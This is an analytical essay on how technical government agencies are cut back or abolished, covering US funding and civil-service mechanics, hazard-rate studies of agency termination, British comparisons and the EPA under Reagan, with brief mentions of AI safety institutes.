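# How technical agencies survive hostile governments, and what that predicts for AI safety institutions

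## What technical agencies are and how governments cut them back

A technical agency is a public body whose main product is expert measurement, testing, research or assessment. Examples include geological surveys, government laboratories and nuclear safety regulators. An agency can fit this definition whether or not it has power over anyone. Governments sometimes come to dislike these agencies, because a finding is inconvenient or because the other party founded them, and may then try to reduce what they are allowed or able to do. The usual term for such a deliberate cut is retrenchment.

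The results of cutting back an agency are hard to predict. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress targeted three science agencies in the US Department of the Interior. It eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service stopped being a separate agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the third target, the US Geological Survey, which was founded in 1879 and survived. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) opens with this case because it contradicts an old belief among political scientists that agencies never die. The three agencies had the same parent department and the same enemies, so neither explains why their fates differed.

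Part of the answer may lie in what an agency does all day. Advising means writing assessments that somebody else can act on or ignore, as the Office of Technology Assessment did for Congress from 1972 to 1995. Testing means measuring a product or a system by a known method, which is much of the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Regulating means binding private parties through rules, licenses or lawsuits, as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do. Plenty of agencies mix these activities. But an adviser that falls silent violates nobody's rights, and few people outside will notice, whereas a regulator that stops issuing licenses holds up somebody's power plant. (The power to hold up power plants also makes enemies, so regulating is not simply the safer line of work.)

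### The American machinery

An American agency needs an authorization, which creates it or permits it to act, and an appropriation, usually annual, which provides its money. Congress normally passes these in separate laws, and *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) explains that it can do one without the other. Congress can authorize a program and then give it nothing, even where the authorizing law names a minimum sum. The agency then keeps its legal duties but has no money to carry them out, and it may not take the money from another account without legal permission. Congress can also fund a program that no law has authorized. Both chambers have rules against this, but they are only rules of procedure, so if Congress sets them aside and appropriates the money, the agency can spend it.

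A president or a department head can also set up a body quickly by executive decision, without a founding law. Closing it is also quick. Lewis points out that the executive can close its own creations alone, while ending an agency created by statute takes an act of Congress. A body without statutory footing (an existence or duties laid down in law) also has a weaker claim to funding. Under House precedents, an executive order does not by itself authorize an appropriation, so a single member can object on the floor and have the funding struck out, unless the House has waived such objections beforehand. A small unit inside a larger agency can often avoid this problem, because a broad statute covering the parent agency may be enough to authorize the unit's funding.

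Congress tried to give some agencies more distance from the president by putting them under independent commissions. Each commission has several members who serve fixed terms, usually with seats for both parties, and the president could remove a member only for a cause such as neglect of duty. Most of this protection against removal is probably gone. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of commissions now likely serve at the president's pleasure. Under a separate ruling the same day, governors of the Federal Reserve do not. The Court did not fully define executive power, but it held that an agency exercises such power when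 it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. A commission that only tested or advised might therefore keep its protection, though this is still uncertain.

Below the leadership, the main distinction is between political appointees and career staff. The president has about 4,000 appointees in a workforce of roughly two million, according to Michigan Public's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026). The Center for Presidential Transition's *Presidential appointments are hard to track and growing* counts 1,340 positions that require Senate confirmation. Career staff fill nearly all the other jobs. Managers can dismiss most career staff only for reasons such as poor performance or misconduct, and only through a formal process that includes an appeal.

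The law exempts "policy-making" and similar jobs from those protections, and President Trump has broadened the exemption by executive order. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, based on powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute. The next president can revoke it. Trump issued the order on policy jobs in 2020, Joe Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump restored it in January 2025 under the name Schedule Policy/Career. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes the administration's reading of the exemption as including people who work with draft regulations or unpublished policy proposals, which could cover many senior scientists. In June 2026 a further order moved about 8,000 employees into the new category, by Lawfare's count. The personnel office had first estimated 50,000, and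 the administration has not ruled out adding more.

The administration has also dismissed career employees outside any such category, arguing that Article II of the Constitution, which vests executive power in the president, overrides civil service law. Federal district judge Jesse Furman rejected that argument in October 2026 (Wagner 2026, *Judge*).

A reduction in force, or RIF, is a layoff for an organizational reason such as a shortage of funds or a reorganization. An agency cannot use one to remove a particular person for poor work, but it can decide whether to hold one, how many jobs to cut and when, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reductions in Force (RIFs)* (2025). Employees normally get 60 days' notice. *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (2026), by Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, sets out new rules that took effect on September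 2, 2026. Agencies now rank employees for layoffs mainly by performance ratings, and appeals go to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel office, instead of a separate appeals board. An agency that will abolish every position in a unit within 180 days does not have to rank anyone, so closing a small technical office takes less procedure than trimming it.

### The tools of retrenchment

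A government that wants to cut back a technical agency has seven main tools. The table lists them roughly in order of how politically difficult they are to use, which depends largely on how many people have to agree in public. The order is a judgment, and some cases won't fit it.

| Tool | Who must consent | What the agency loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving posts vacant | Nobody outside the executive branch | Decisions, then experience |
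| Appointing opponents | The Senate for confirmed posts; nobody for most others | Direction |
| Stopping publication | Nobody, unless a statute requires the report | Influence |
| Cutting staff | Nobody outside the executive branch, though courts can intervene | Capacity |
| Cutting the budget | Both houses of Congress and the president, in the spending law | Capacity |
| Moving or merging the body | Congress, where a statute fixes the structure; otherwise the executive | Separate identity |
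| Repealing the founding law | Both houses of Congress and the president | Legal existence and duties |

Leaving posts vacant is an easy way to cut an agency back because nothing visibly happens. An agency can abolish a job without a layoff by moving an employee into an empty post and leaving the old one unfilled. If a commission has a quorum rule, enough empty seats stop it from making decisions. Hostile appointments are more conspicuous, at least where the Senate has to confirm them. But a president can temporarily bypass the Senate, because the Vacancies Act lets acting officials fill in, according to Nextgov's *Did Trump shrink the government?* (2021). Many political posts need no confirmation. One class of them, Schedule C, had 1,835 occupants in January 2026, the most in at least 40 years, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*.

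Stopping publication does the most harm to an adviser, because a government can withhold an assessment, whereas a regulator has to announce a decision for it to have any effect. Freedom-of-information law may force the release of some of the assessment, subject to exemptions.

In *Structural Deregulation* (2021), the law professors Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs use the term in their title for several of these methods, along with giving an agency busywork and damaging its reputation. They contrast these methods with repealing a regulation. A repeal typically has to follow a public procedure, opponents can challenge it in court, and a later administration can reverse it fairly easily. Undermining an agency's capacity leaves much less for a court to review. The federal rulemaking statute exempts agency management and personnel from its procedures, and administrations can work around the laws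 on vacancies and the civil service. Freeman and Jacobs openly criticize the practice, but they find it under Nixon and Reagan as well as in Trump's first term, and they expect that a president of any party could use the same methods.

Staff cuts are harder to hide, and they show why it matters whether a law requires an agency's work, even when nobody proposes to abolish the agency. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to prepare large-scale layoffs, starting with employees who "perform functions not mandated by statute or other law" and whom agencies would normally send home in a government shutdown. Offices that officials had created at their own discretion were therefore among the first at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14210* (2025) adds that the follow-up memorandum referred agencies to their 2019 shutdown plans, which may leave out any unit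 created since.

Courts have been an uneven check on these cuts. Supreme Court orders allowed the 2025 layoffs to continue (Bednar, *Reductions in Force Challenges in the Federal Courts*, 2025). That October, a district judge barred layoffs tied to a government shutdown, finding them "both illegal and in excess of authority" (Partnership for Public Service, *Reductions in force during the government shutdown*, 2025). Meanwhile, federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to a Partnership estimate reported by the American Institute of Physics. Resignations, retirements and dismissals reduced the career members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top managers, from 8,127 to 5,837 in about a year.

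Cutting an agency's budget requires Congress, but it takes little action because annual funding expires by itself. Opponents only have to keep the agency out of the next spending law, without repealing anything. Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment by withdrawing its funding in 1995. Presidents have also refused to spend money that Congress appropriated, a practice called impoundment. Congress passed a law against it in 1974, after Nixon impounded funds, but Freeman and Jacobs count that law among the ones a determined president can work around.

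Moving or merging an agency is slower. For more than a century, presidents have sought and obtained authority from Congress before reorganizing the government, as the campaign group Protect Democracy notes in *Threat to RIF in Shutdown* (2025). The reasons for a move may be more political than administrative. Early in the Eisenhower administration, the agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its functions to two other services. The bureau had made unwelcome predictions of cotton prices, and, in Lewis's account, its community survey in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives because it touched on race.

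A British prime minister can create, merge or abolish ministries without a new act of Parliament. In 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the three-year-old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among other departments. Dunlop calls this a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*.

Repeal removes an agency's legal duties, which budget cuts cannot do. It is also the most politically difficult tool, because opponents must win an open vote on whether the agency should exist. Republicans tried to abolish the Departments of Commerce, Education and Energy in the 1990s and failed each time.

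### What can survive

Asking only whether an agency survived is too blunt, because governments can cut an agency back in many ways. Termination is the end of an agency as an organization. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone does not count, and neither does a transfer of the whole agency into a larger body. A hollowed-out agency still exists but lacks the staff, money, leadership or freedom to publish that it needs to work. An agency can also lose its independence with every post filled and its budget intact, if political leaders decide what its experts may find.

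So there are four things to look for, and they can survive separately.

- **The organization.** The Geological Survey kept its own in 1995, and the Bureau of Mines did not.
- **The function.** When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board in the Department of Transportation to carry on the remaining work.
- **The capacity.** This means enough people, money and expertise to do the work properly, and it can drain away while the statute and the sign on the door stay as they were.
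- **The independence.** The Federal Trade Commission kept its organization and its functions after *Slaughter*, but its members lost their protection from dismissal.

Where an agency sits in government, how deep political appointments reach into it and how close it is to the White House all affect what it produces. This is why Lewis thinks terminating an agency matters even when its work moves elsewhere.

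An agency can lose its independence without losing its capacity, and whether it loses both can also indicate the president's motive. Bednar argues in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (2025) that a president needs both control of an agency and a competent agency to have power over policy. A president who wants to use a technical agency therefore has a reason to keep its experts while taking charge of them, but a president who wants its work to stop does not. If an agency is losing both its experts and its independence, the president probably wants its work to stop.

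Governments began setting up technical agencies for artificial intelligence in 2023. The US AI center, a unit of NIST, was first called the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and is now CAISSI. The UK AI institute, also first called the AI Safety Institute, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. These two bodies mainly test and advise, while the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, also helps enforce the EU's AI Act. Neither the American nor the British name change was a termination under Lewis's rule, but a name is poor evidence about the other three things on the list.

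## How often agencies are abolished and what raises the risk

Political scientists have counted several times how many agencies disappear, and an influential early count found very few. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. According to Lewis, Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies, or about 6%, had disappeared.

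Kaufman's sample made a low death rate almost certain. He used two dates half a century apart, so an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 is on neither list. The 421 also include agencies that opened after 1923 and still existed in 1973, which could hardly count as deaths. Nearly all the deaths must have come from the smaller group that existed in 1923, where the death rate was higher than 6%. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less durable.

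Lewis instead tracked agencies from their creation, using the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government, to list those that opened between 1946 and 1997, however briefly they lasted. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. His article gives this share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article. Many of these agencies ended quietly. For example, the Economic Policy Board absorbed the Council on Economic Policy in 1974, a year after the council opened.

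### The hazard rate and the Cox model

The 59% figure combines agencies created fifty years before the study period ended with agencies created only one or two years before. A better measure is the hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Lewis's data include 251 terminations over 6,550 agency-years (one for each year that each agency existed), so the average hazard was about 3.8% a year. If every agency faced that hazard every year, half would be gone after about 18 years.

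Formally, the hazard at age t is a limit as the interval Δt shrinks to zero:

h(t) = lim Pr(the agency ends between t and t + Δt, given that it exists at t) ÷ Δt

To find out what raises the hazard, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, which is also common in medical research:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which depends only on the agency's age. Each x describes the agency or its political surroundings in a given year, usually as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each b is a coefficient that the researcher estimates from the data. Whenever an agency ends, the method compares it with all the others that reached that age. Agencies that still existed in 1997 stay in the comparison up to the age they had reached that year.

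If two agencies of the same age differ only in whether a statute created them, dividing the statutory agency's hazard by the other's cancels h₀(t) and everything else they share. The result is exp(b), the hazard ratio. Lewis's coefficient for a statute is −0.73, and exp(−0.73) is 0.48, so a statutory agency has slightly less than half the hazard of an otherwise identical one that the executive set up alone. The table converts the main coefficients of his first model in the same way, and its last column gives the 95% range calculated from his standard errors.

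| Circumstance | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute created the agency | −0.73 | 0.48 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| President's party differs from the one at the founding | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.21 to 2.35 |
| One party holds the presidency and Congress | 0.67 | 1.95 | 1.43 to 2.67 |
| House majority differs from the one at the founding | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.93 to 1.81 |
| Republican president | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1.11 to 1.92 |
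| War | 0.96 | 2.61 | 1.91 to 3.57 |
| Temporary by design | 1.30 | 3.67 | 1.92 to 7.01 |
| Own line in the budget | −0.14 | 0.87 | 0.67 to 1.12 |

War puts agencies at risk because Congress has usually let wartime presidents reorganize the government. Unified government, in which one party holds the presidency and Congress, roughly doubles the hazard of abolition. Under divided government, an agency's defenders are more likely to hold at least one branch. Whether an agency had its own line in the budget, which Lewis used as a rough sign of size, made no clear difference. His results for political factors were similar when he replaced party labels with measures of how liberal or conservative the president and the House were.

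An agency that the executive created without a statute, and that now faces a president of the other party and a unified government, has about 6.8 times the hazard of one with a statute, a friendly president and a divided government. The coefficients for these three differences add up to 0.73 + 0.52 + 0.67 = 1.92, so their hazard ratios multiply to exp(1.92), or about 6.8. If the second agency had a 1% chance of ending each year, the first would have a nearly 7% chance. After ten years at those rates, about 90% of agencies like the second would still exist, but only about half of those like the first.

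A statute offers only limited protection. By the same arithmetic, a statutory agency facing a hostile president and unified government has 1.6 times the hazard of abolition of a non-statutory agency with political allies.

Lewis's second model adds a term for the most extreme political change, in which one party controlled everything at the founding and the other party controls everything now. He writes that this raises the hazard by 236%, and by over 260% in the first year of a new administration. The coefficients in his table for a changed president (0.41), unified government (0.56) and the extra term (0.75) correspond to increases of 51%, 75% and 112%, which add up to almost exactly the first figure. Adding another 22% for a new administration gives the second. But the effects should be multiplied. With the small negative coefficient for a changed House majority (−0.14) included, the hazard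 before the new-administration effect is about 4.9 times as high (exp(1.58)).

That ratio compares the agency with one under divided government whose founding parties still hold the presidency and the House. A more natural comparison is with an agency whose founding party still controls everything. The ratio then falls to 2.8, because both agencies face unified government and the coefficient for unified government cancels out.

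These ratios are associations. If Congress passes founding laws mainly for agencies that already have broad support, some of the 0.48 reflects that support rather than the law. Lewis thinks a statute protects an agency partly by making it easier to win allies on the committees that authorize and fund it. The model also assumes that every agency will eventually end. When Lewis added simulated cases in which the surviving agencies lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years, the coefficients for fixed characteristics such as a statute became smaller but remained significant.

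### Age, money and insulation

Lewis's ratios don't show how the risk changes as an agency ages, because the baseline hazard cancels out. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied that change in agencies from the same period and found that the hazard rises at first, peaks five years after the start and then falls. This fits neither the old theory that agencies are weakest at the start and become steadily safer as they gain clients and allies, nor the argument that founders protect a new agency well but the protection wears off as their coalition breaks up. An agency that opened in 2023 will be five years old in 2028.

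Carpenter and Lewis explain this with a model of a politician who cannot tell at first whether a new agency will be loyal and competent. The politician waits for evidence, which arrives rarely and is usually bad news, because terminating an agency is expensive and nearly impossible to undo. Few agencies are abolished in their first years because nobody knows enough about them yet, and an agency that gets through the next few years without a serious failure seems more likely to be loyal and competent. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that a similar curve could appear if an agency's founding coalition faded and its clientele then grew, so the shape alone doesn't prove their explanation.

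Politics also affects what happens after an agency fails. In the early 1950s, congressional investigators found that outsiders had influenced loans at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties agreed that something was wrong, but Democrats mostly wanted to reorganize the agency, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

Their model also makes an odd prediction about money, and the data support it. Politicians nearly always present the closing of an agency as a saving, yet agencies were less likely to die when the deficit was high. Closing one costs money in the short run. The government has to pay severance and may have to spend more elsewhere to win over the agency's supporters. It must also still carry out whatever duties remain in law. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most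 of its programs would continue anyway. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study of earlier proposals that put the savings at $3.5 million. (She was defending her own department, but the broader research on terminations also finds that they rarely save what their sponsors promise.)

Lewis also wrote a 2004 article on how long agencies last if they are insulated from the president, as Congress intended independent commissions to be. Carpenter and Lewis summarize his research as showing that some insulated agencies outlive those without such protection. That evidence predates *Slaughter*, so it may not apply to a commission founded today.

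A program can also end while its agency survives. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, found a similar partisan pattern among federal programs. A program is more likely to end once the party makeup of Congress has shifted from what it was when the program was enacted.

### Parties and ministers in Britain

The American results suggest that British agencies should be vulnerable to abolition, because a British government normally controls the House of Commons, no separately elected president can block it, and power has usually passed between two large parties. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, therefore expected a change of governing party to have a large effect. They followed 723 arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers, from 1985 to 2008.

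Greasley and Hanretty recorded 420 terminations, or about 7.4 for every 100 agency-years. That is nearly twice the American rate, partly because they use a wider definition that includes mergers, splits and replacements. They argue that credibility belongs to a particular named organization with a track record, and that its successor has to earn it again.

Greasley and Hanretty found that partisan change had almost no effect on whether agencies survived. They placed each government on a left-right scale and measured the distance between the current government and the one that had founded the agency. An increase of one standard deviation in that distance multiplied the hazard of abolition by 1.00, with a 95% range of 0.89 to 1.12. However, at ordinary levels of public debt, right-wing governments ended more agencies than left-wing ones, whoever had founded them.

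They suggest three explanations. British governments may not build their own politics into new agencies the way American ones do. Each party may leave the other's agencies alone, hoping the other will do the same. Or agencies may give up some of their independence, adjusting to a new government just enough that it sees no need to abolish them.

An agency's purpose and legal form made more difference. Greasley and Hanretty found that regulators had half the abolition hazard of bodies that represent consumers or other groups (0.50, with a range of 0.34 to 0.75). Agencies whose main purpose was to supply expertise had about three-quarters of the hazard of those representative bodies (0.76), a result of borderline statistical significance. Non-ministerial departments and public bodies with executive functions had about half the hazard of advisory committees (0.54).

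Together, these ratios imply that an expert advisory committee had about 2.8 times the hazard of a regulator with executive functions. This fits the suspicion that a government can drop an adviser more easily than a regulator. The evidence for the effect of legal form is stronger than the evidence for the effect of purpose. The ranges for regulators and expert bodies overlap, and when the two researchers separately sorted the agencies by purpose, they agreed on only 76% before settling their differences.

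Personal politics seems to matter more than party for British executive agencies, which exist mainly to carry out government tasks efficiently and which Greasley and Hanretty left out. James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied these agencies between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention. An agency's performance against its targets was not associated with its risk of being ended, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on money from the government's budget had some protection.

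The two British studies are compatible if the main threat is a new minister who wants to make visible changes. Ministers change more often than governing parties do, so an agency may have to win new supporters several times between elections. Distance from ministers may also have protected the bodies in Greasley and Hanretty's sample. Comparing the two studies can't show whether it did, because the bodies differ in their work as well as in their distance from ministers.

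### What the counts leave out

Lewis's list omits purely advisory bodies, research and educational institutions such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and offices too small for the *Manual*. Many technical agencies fall into one of these groups. The British data include advisory committees, which were terminated more often than executive bodies. The American hazard rates may therefore understate the risk to a small office that only gives advice.

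His rates would be higher if he counted renamings and whole transfers as terminations. He concedes that the total would also rise if it included agencies whose missions had changed so much that they were no longer really the same. A government can use any of these changes to get different work from an agency without adding to the number of terminations.

Relying on famous cases risks survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the agencies that survived because the others are forgotten. Lewis suspects this is one reason agencies from before 1946 seem so sturdy. People know the Geological Survey because it still exists, but few have heard of the Grain Futures Administration or the US Shipping Board, which no longer exist.

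A collection of case studies can contain the same error as Kaufman's sample. If every well-known technical agency that outlasted a hostile government had a founding statute and an industry on its side, that would prove very little, because the agencies that died might have had both too. Testing whether a protection works requires comparing the death rates of agencies with and without it, which requires a list of births and deaths. Famous deaths can also mislead. The end of the Office of Technology Assessment was public, so it appears in most discussions of the subject, whereas hardly anyone remembers an office that a department absorbed without a fight. Case histories are useful for showing how an attack or a defense worked, but the hazard ratios are a better guide to how often it works.

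These counts all miss hollowing out, because an agency that still has a name, a law and a handful of employees is counted as a survivor. They also miss partial cuts. In 2010, for example, a new British government reportedly considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency, but it kept the agency and took away its responsibility for food labeling.

### Which American agencies lost staff in 2025

This gap in the statistics matters much more under the second Trump administration. Lewis (2026) reports in *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* that 200,000 federal workers left in the administration's first eight months. Five bodies, including the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Election Commission, lost the quorum they needed to make certain decisions, partly because the president had fired members. A count of terminations like Lewis's from 2002 would include none of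 this, because an agency that loses its quorum has not been terminated.

The administration went further at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which handled foreign aid. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting operation under Elon Musk, did much of the work. According to Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding*, DOGE fired the staff, cut off access to the computers and took the sign off the building. It did not ask Congress to repeal the law behind the agency. In Lewis's older data, statutory agencies had about half the hazard of the others (a ratio of 0.48), which he explained partly by saying that only Congress could end them. If a president can empty such an agency without Congress, the statute protects it less than that ratio suggests.

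The cuts varied widely by agency. USAID lost 92% of its staff, the Council on Environmental Quality 51% and the Department of Homeland Security 1% (American University, 2026). Science agencies as a group lost almost 12% of their workers between September 2024 and December 2025, according to E&E News' *Trump slashed 95,000 jobs across science agencies*.

DOGE was more likely to lay off staff at agencies perceived as liberal. In February 2025 the political scientist Adam Bonica compared its layoffs with a 2014 survey in which more than 1,500 federal executives had rated agencies as liberal or conservative. Policy Analysis Lab's *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* reproduces his test with 118 agencies. Among agencies with the same staff numbers and budget, the probability of layoffs fell by 21 percentage points with each one-point step toward the conservative end of a scale from −2 to +2.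 Ideology, staff numbers and budget together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in layoffs.

The survey was more than ten years old by then, and a new one would have been unreliable because experts who knew which agencies had suffered might have let that affect their answers. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, instead used three AI language models released before the layoffs began. Wu gave them all 7,503 possible pairs of 123 agencies, asked which agency in each pair people perceive as more liberal, and computed scores from the answers, much as chess ratings are computed from game results. The scores correlated closely with the old survey (between 0.80 and 0.90) and also predicted which agencies had layoffs up to May 12, 2025.

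Wu then used one of the models to score agencies on how much people see them as producing or spreading knowledge, which no survey had covered. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health scored highest. Agencies with high scores were more likely to have had layoffs, and part of this association remained after Wu controlled for ideology. So knowledge agencies do not seem to be at higher risk only because they look liberal.

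This result is weaker than the one on ideology. Wu had nothing to check the knowledge scores against, and he makes no claim about causes. Both tests also record only whether an agency had any forced layoffs, so an agency that dismissed one team counts the same as USAID. Still, the result is bad news for technical agencies, because most of them exist to produce knowledge. Neither staff numbers nor budget had a clear effect in Wu's analysis, and in Bonica's test agencies with larger budgets were, if anything, slightly more likely to have layoffs.

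## Cutting an agency from within: the EPA from 1981 to 1983 and since 2025

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has survived under any definition of termination, because it has existed continuously since 1970. But two presidents have cut it severely while leaving the laws it enforces in place. Ronald Reagan's effort began in 1981 and broke down in March 1983, and the agency then recovered much of what it had lost. Donald Trump's second-term effort began in January 2025 and continues.

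President Nixon created the EPA through a reorganization plan that combined ten existing programs. Congress gave it most of its duties over the next decade, and by the time Reagan took office it was enforcing at least a dozen statutes on air, water, pesticides, toxic chemicals and waste. Reagan believed that environmental rules burdened industry, but his administration did not use the Clean Air Act's scheduled renewal in 1982 to ask Congress for weaker laws, according to Golden's *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000), a study of four agencies in the Reagan years. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had recommended "proper administrative direction and not legislative remedy." Acting through the agency instead of Congress also spared Reagan a public fight over popular laws.

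### How the Reagan administration cut the agency back

Reagan started with appointments, choosing Anne Gorsuch to run the agency. The White House picked all but two of the senior appointees under her. An agency head usually resists at least some of the cuts proposed by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, but Gorsuch defended them before Congress. Golden quotes the political scientist Richard Waterman, who thinks her support removed an important obstacle to the cuts. If Gorsuch had testified that they would stop the EPA from doing what the law required, members of Congress could have justified making smaller ones more easily.

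The agency's total budget is a poor guide to what happened next, because most of it was grants for building sewage treatment plants. The total rose from $3.0 billion in fiscal 1981 to $3.7 billion in fiscal 1983, according to the EPA. The grants accounted for $2.4 billion of the $3.7 billion that Reagan requested for 1984. *The Environmental Protection Agency* (Thomasian, Rubin and Hoffman, 1983), a Congressional Budget Office paper, separates out the four main regulatory programs (air, water, hazardous waste and toxic substances) and adjusts their spending for inflation. The table gives the paper's figures in 1982 dollars. The last column shows the actual staff of the whole agency, from EPA records.

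| Fiscal year | Four programs | Enforcement within them | Enforcement staff | Staff of whole agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $844 million | $82 million | 1,513 | 12,667 |
| 1982 | $674 million | $68 million | 1,307 | 11,402 |
| 1983 (estimate) | $590 million | $49 million | 1,011 | 10,832 |
| 1984 (request) | $474 million | $50 million | 990 | 11,420 |

In two years the four programs lost 30% of their funding in real terms. Enforcement lost 40% of its funding and a third of its staff, while the whole agency lost about 14% of its staff. Some of the cuts had an innocent explanation, since the water program was close to finishing the discharge standards the law required and the states were taking over more of the work. But federal grants to the states for that work were falling too, and in a 1982 survey only a few states expected to be able to make up the loss.

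Gorsuch reorganized the Office of Enforcement three times in twelve months. One reorganization abolished it and scattered its lawyers, engineers and scientists among other offices. A former enforcement official told Golden that the office lost at least six months of work to the moves, and a lawyer remembered having nothing to do because the files were "in boxes somewhere." It is still unclear whether Gorsuch meant to slow enforcement. Golden lists other explanations, including a sincere attempt at efficiency and incompetence.

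The EPA normally sues polluters by referring cases to the Justice Department. By April 1982 it had withdrawn 43 of these referrals, which it described as streamlining. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed only whether the withdrawal procedures were reasonable, because the EPA and the Justice Department both had discretion over which cases to pursue (*Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs*, 1982). An agency that drops a lawsuit usually hasn't broken the law, unlike one that misses a statutory deadline.

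Criminal enforcement, by contrast, expanded. The Environmental Law Institute points out that the EPA created an Office of Criminal Enforcement in 1981 and hired full-time investigators in 1982, at a time when both parties wanted to be tough on all kinds of criminals.

New regulations also had to get past the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews rules for the White House. It could hold up a rule for a year without formally rejecting it. One career official told Golden that OIRA "did nothing in writing," which made its decisions hard to challenge.

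Gorsuch's aides kept lists of career employees whose politics they distrusted. A 1978 law had weakened the job protections of senior managers, and a transfer out of Washington could work as a dismissal, because anyone who could not move had to resign. In the enforcement office, appointees kept notes on career lawyers' performance in a "green book" and asked candidates for one set of posts whether they belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Under Gorsuch's predecessor, about a dozen people could sign off on regulations and similar documents for the administrator, but Gorsuch created a bottleneck by limiting that authority to herself and one aide.

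### What happened to enforcement

Annual budget figures can't show which of these methods changed the agency's work, because several of them began within the same year. Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, used monthly data from 1977 to 1985 to separate them. He had two series: how often the EPA monitored air pollution, and how often it acted against violators. He then tested whether each series shifted after particular political events, using a method that the statisticians George Box and George Tiao had developed. A common form of their model is:

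yₜ = [ω ÷ (1 − δB)] Iₜ + Nₜ

Here yₜ is the number of enforcement actions in month t. Iₜ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and Nₜ is the variation that would have occurred anyway, including seasonal patterns and carry-over between months. ω is the change in the first month. B shifts the series back by one month, and δ is the fraction of the effect that carries over to the next month, so the total effect builds up toward ω ÷ (1 − δ). If an event reduced enforcement by 10 actions in the first month and δ was 0.5, the eventual reduction would be 20 actions a month.

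The events were Reagan's inauguration and the change of leadership that followed, the start of the reduced budget in October 1981, and Gorsuch's resignation in March 1983. Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, reports that enforcement rose around the inauguration and stayed high for several months, even though Reagan had replaced nearly everyone he could. It fell when the budget cut took effect. After Gorsuch resigned, it quickly returned to its 1980 level and then kept rising. When Wood converted the same data to annual totals, the early resistance disappeared and the agency seemed to have simply obeyed the president.

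Wood concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency with large resources and "a zeal for their use." The timing partly supports him, since the arrival of leaders hostile to regulation did not by itself reduce enforcement. It is harder to say why the budget cut did, because it both took away money and showed the staff that Congress agreed with the president. The rise in enforcement after March 1983 is also hard to explain, because new leaders arrived at about the time congressional pressure peaked.

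Other agencies seem to have been more obedient. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined similar series from seven agencies in the late 1970s and early 1980s and found that all seven responded to political control. Appointments were the most effective tool, ahead of budgets, new laws, signals from Congress and reorganizations. This suggests that the months in which the EPA's clean air staff carried on despite their new leaders were unusual, and that a technical agency should not count on a similar period.

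Nearly all of the 21 senior career officials Golden interviewed at the EPA said that they had cooperated with Gorsuch's team. They denied leaking or deliberately working slowly. Only one had argued openly with the appointees, and he was given a series of jobs with less and less responsibility. The director of the noise pollution office believed in its work but closed it when ordered to, making sure only that nobody lost a job. A 1972 law required the EPA to set noise standards, but he thought the executive branch had the right to close the office itself. Another official disliked cost-benefit analysis but produced one on lead in gasoline so good that OMB showed it to other agencies as a model.

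Many of the others "hunkered down," stopped working unpaid overtime and waited for the appointees to leave. Some people quit, especially in the enforcement office, but they mostly blamed the constant moves and how the appointees treated them. They rarely blamed Reagan's policies.

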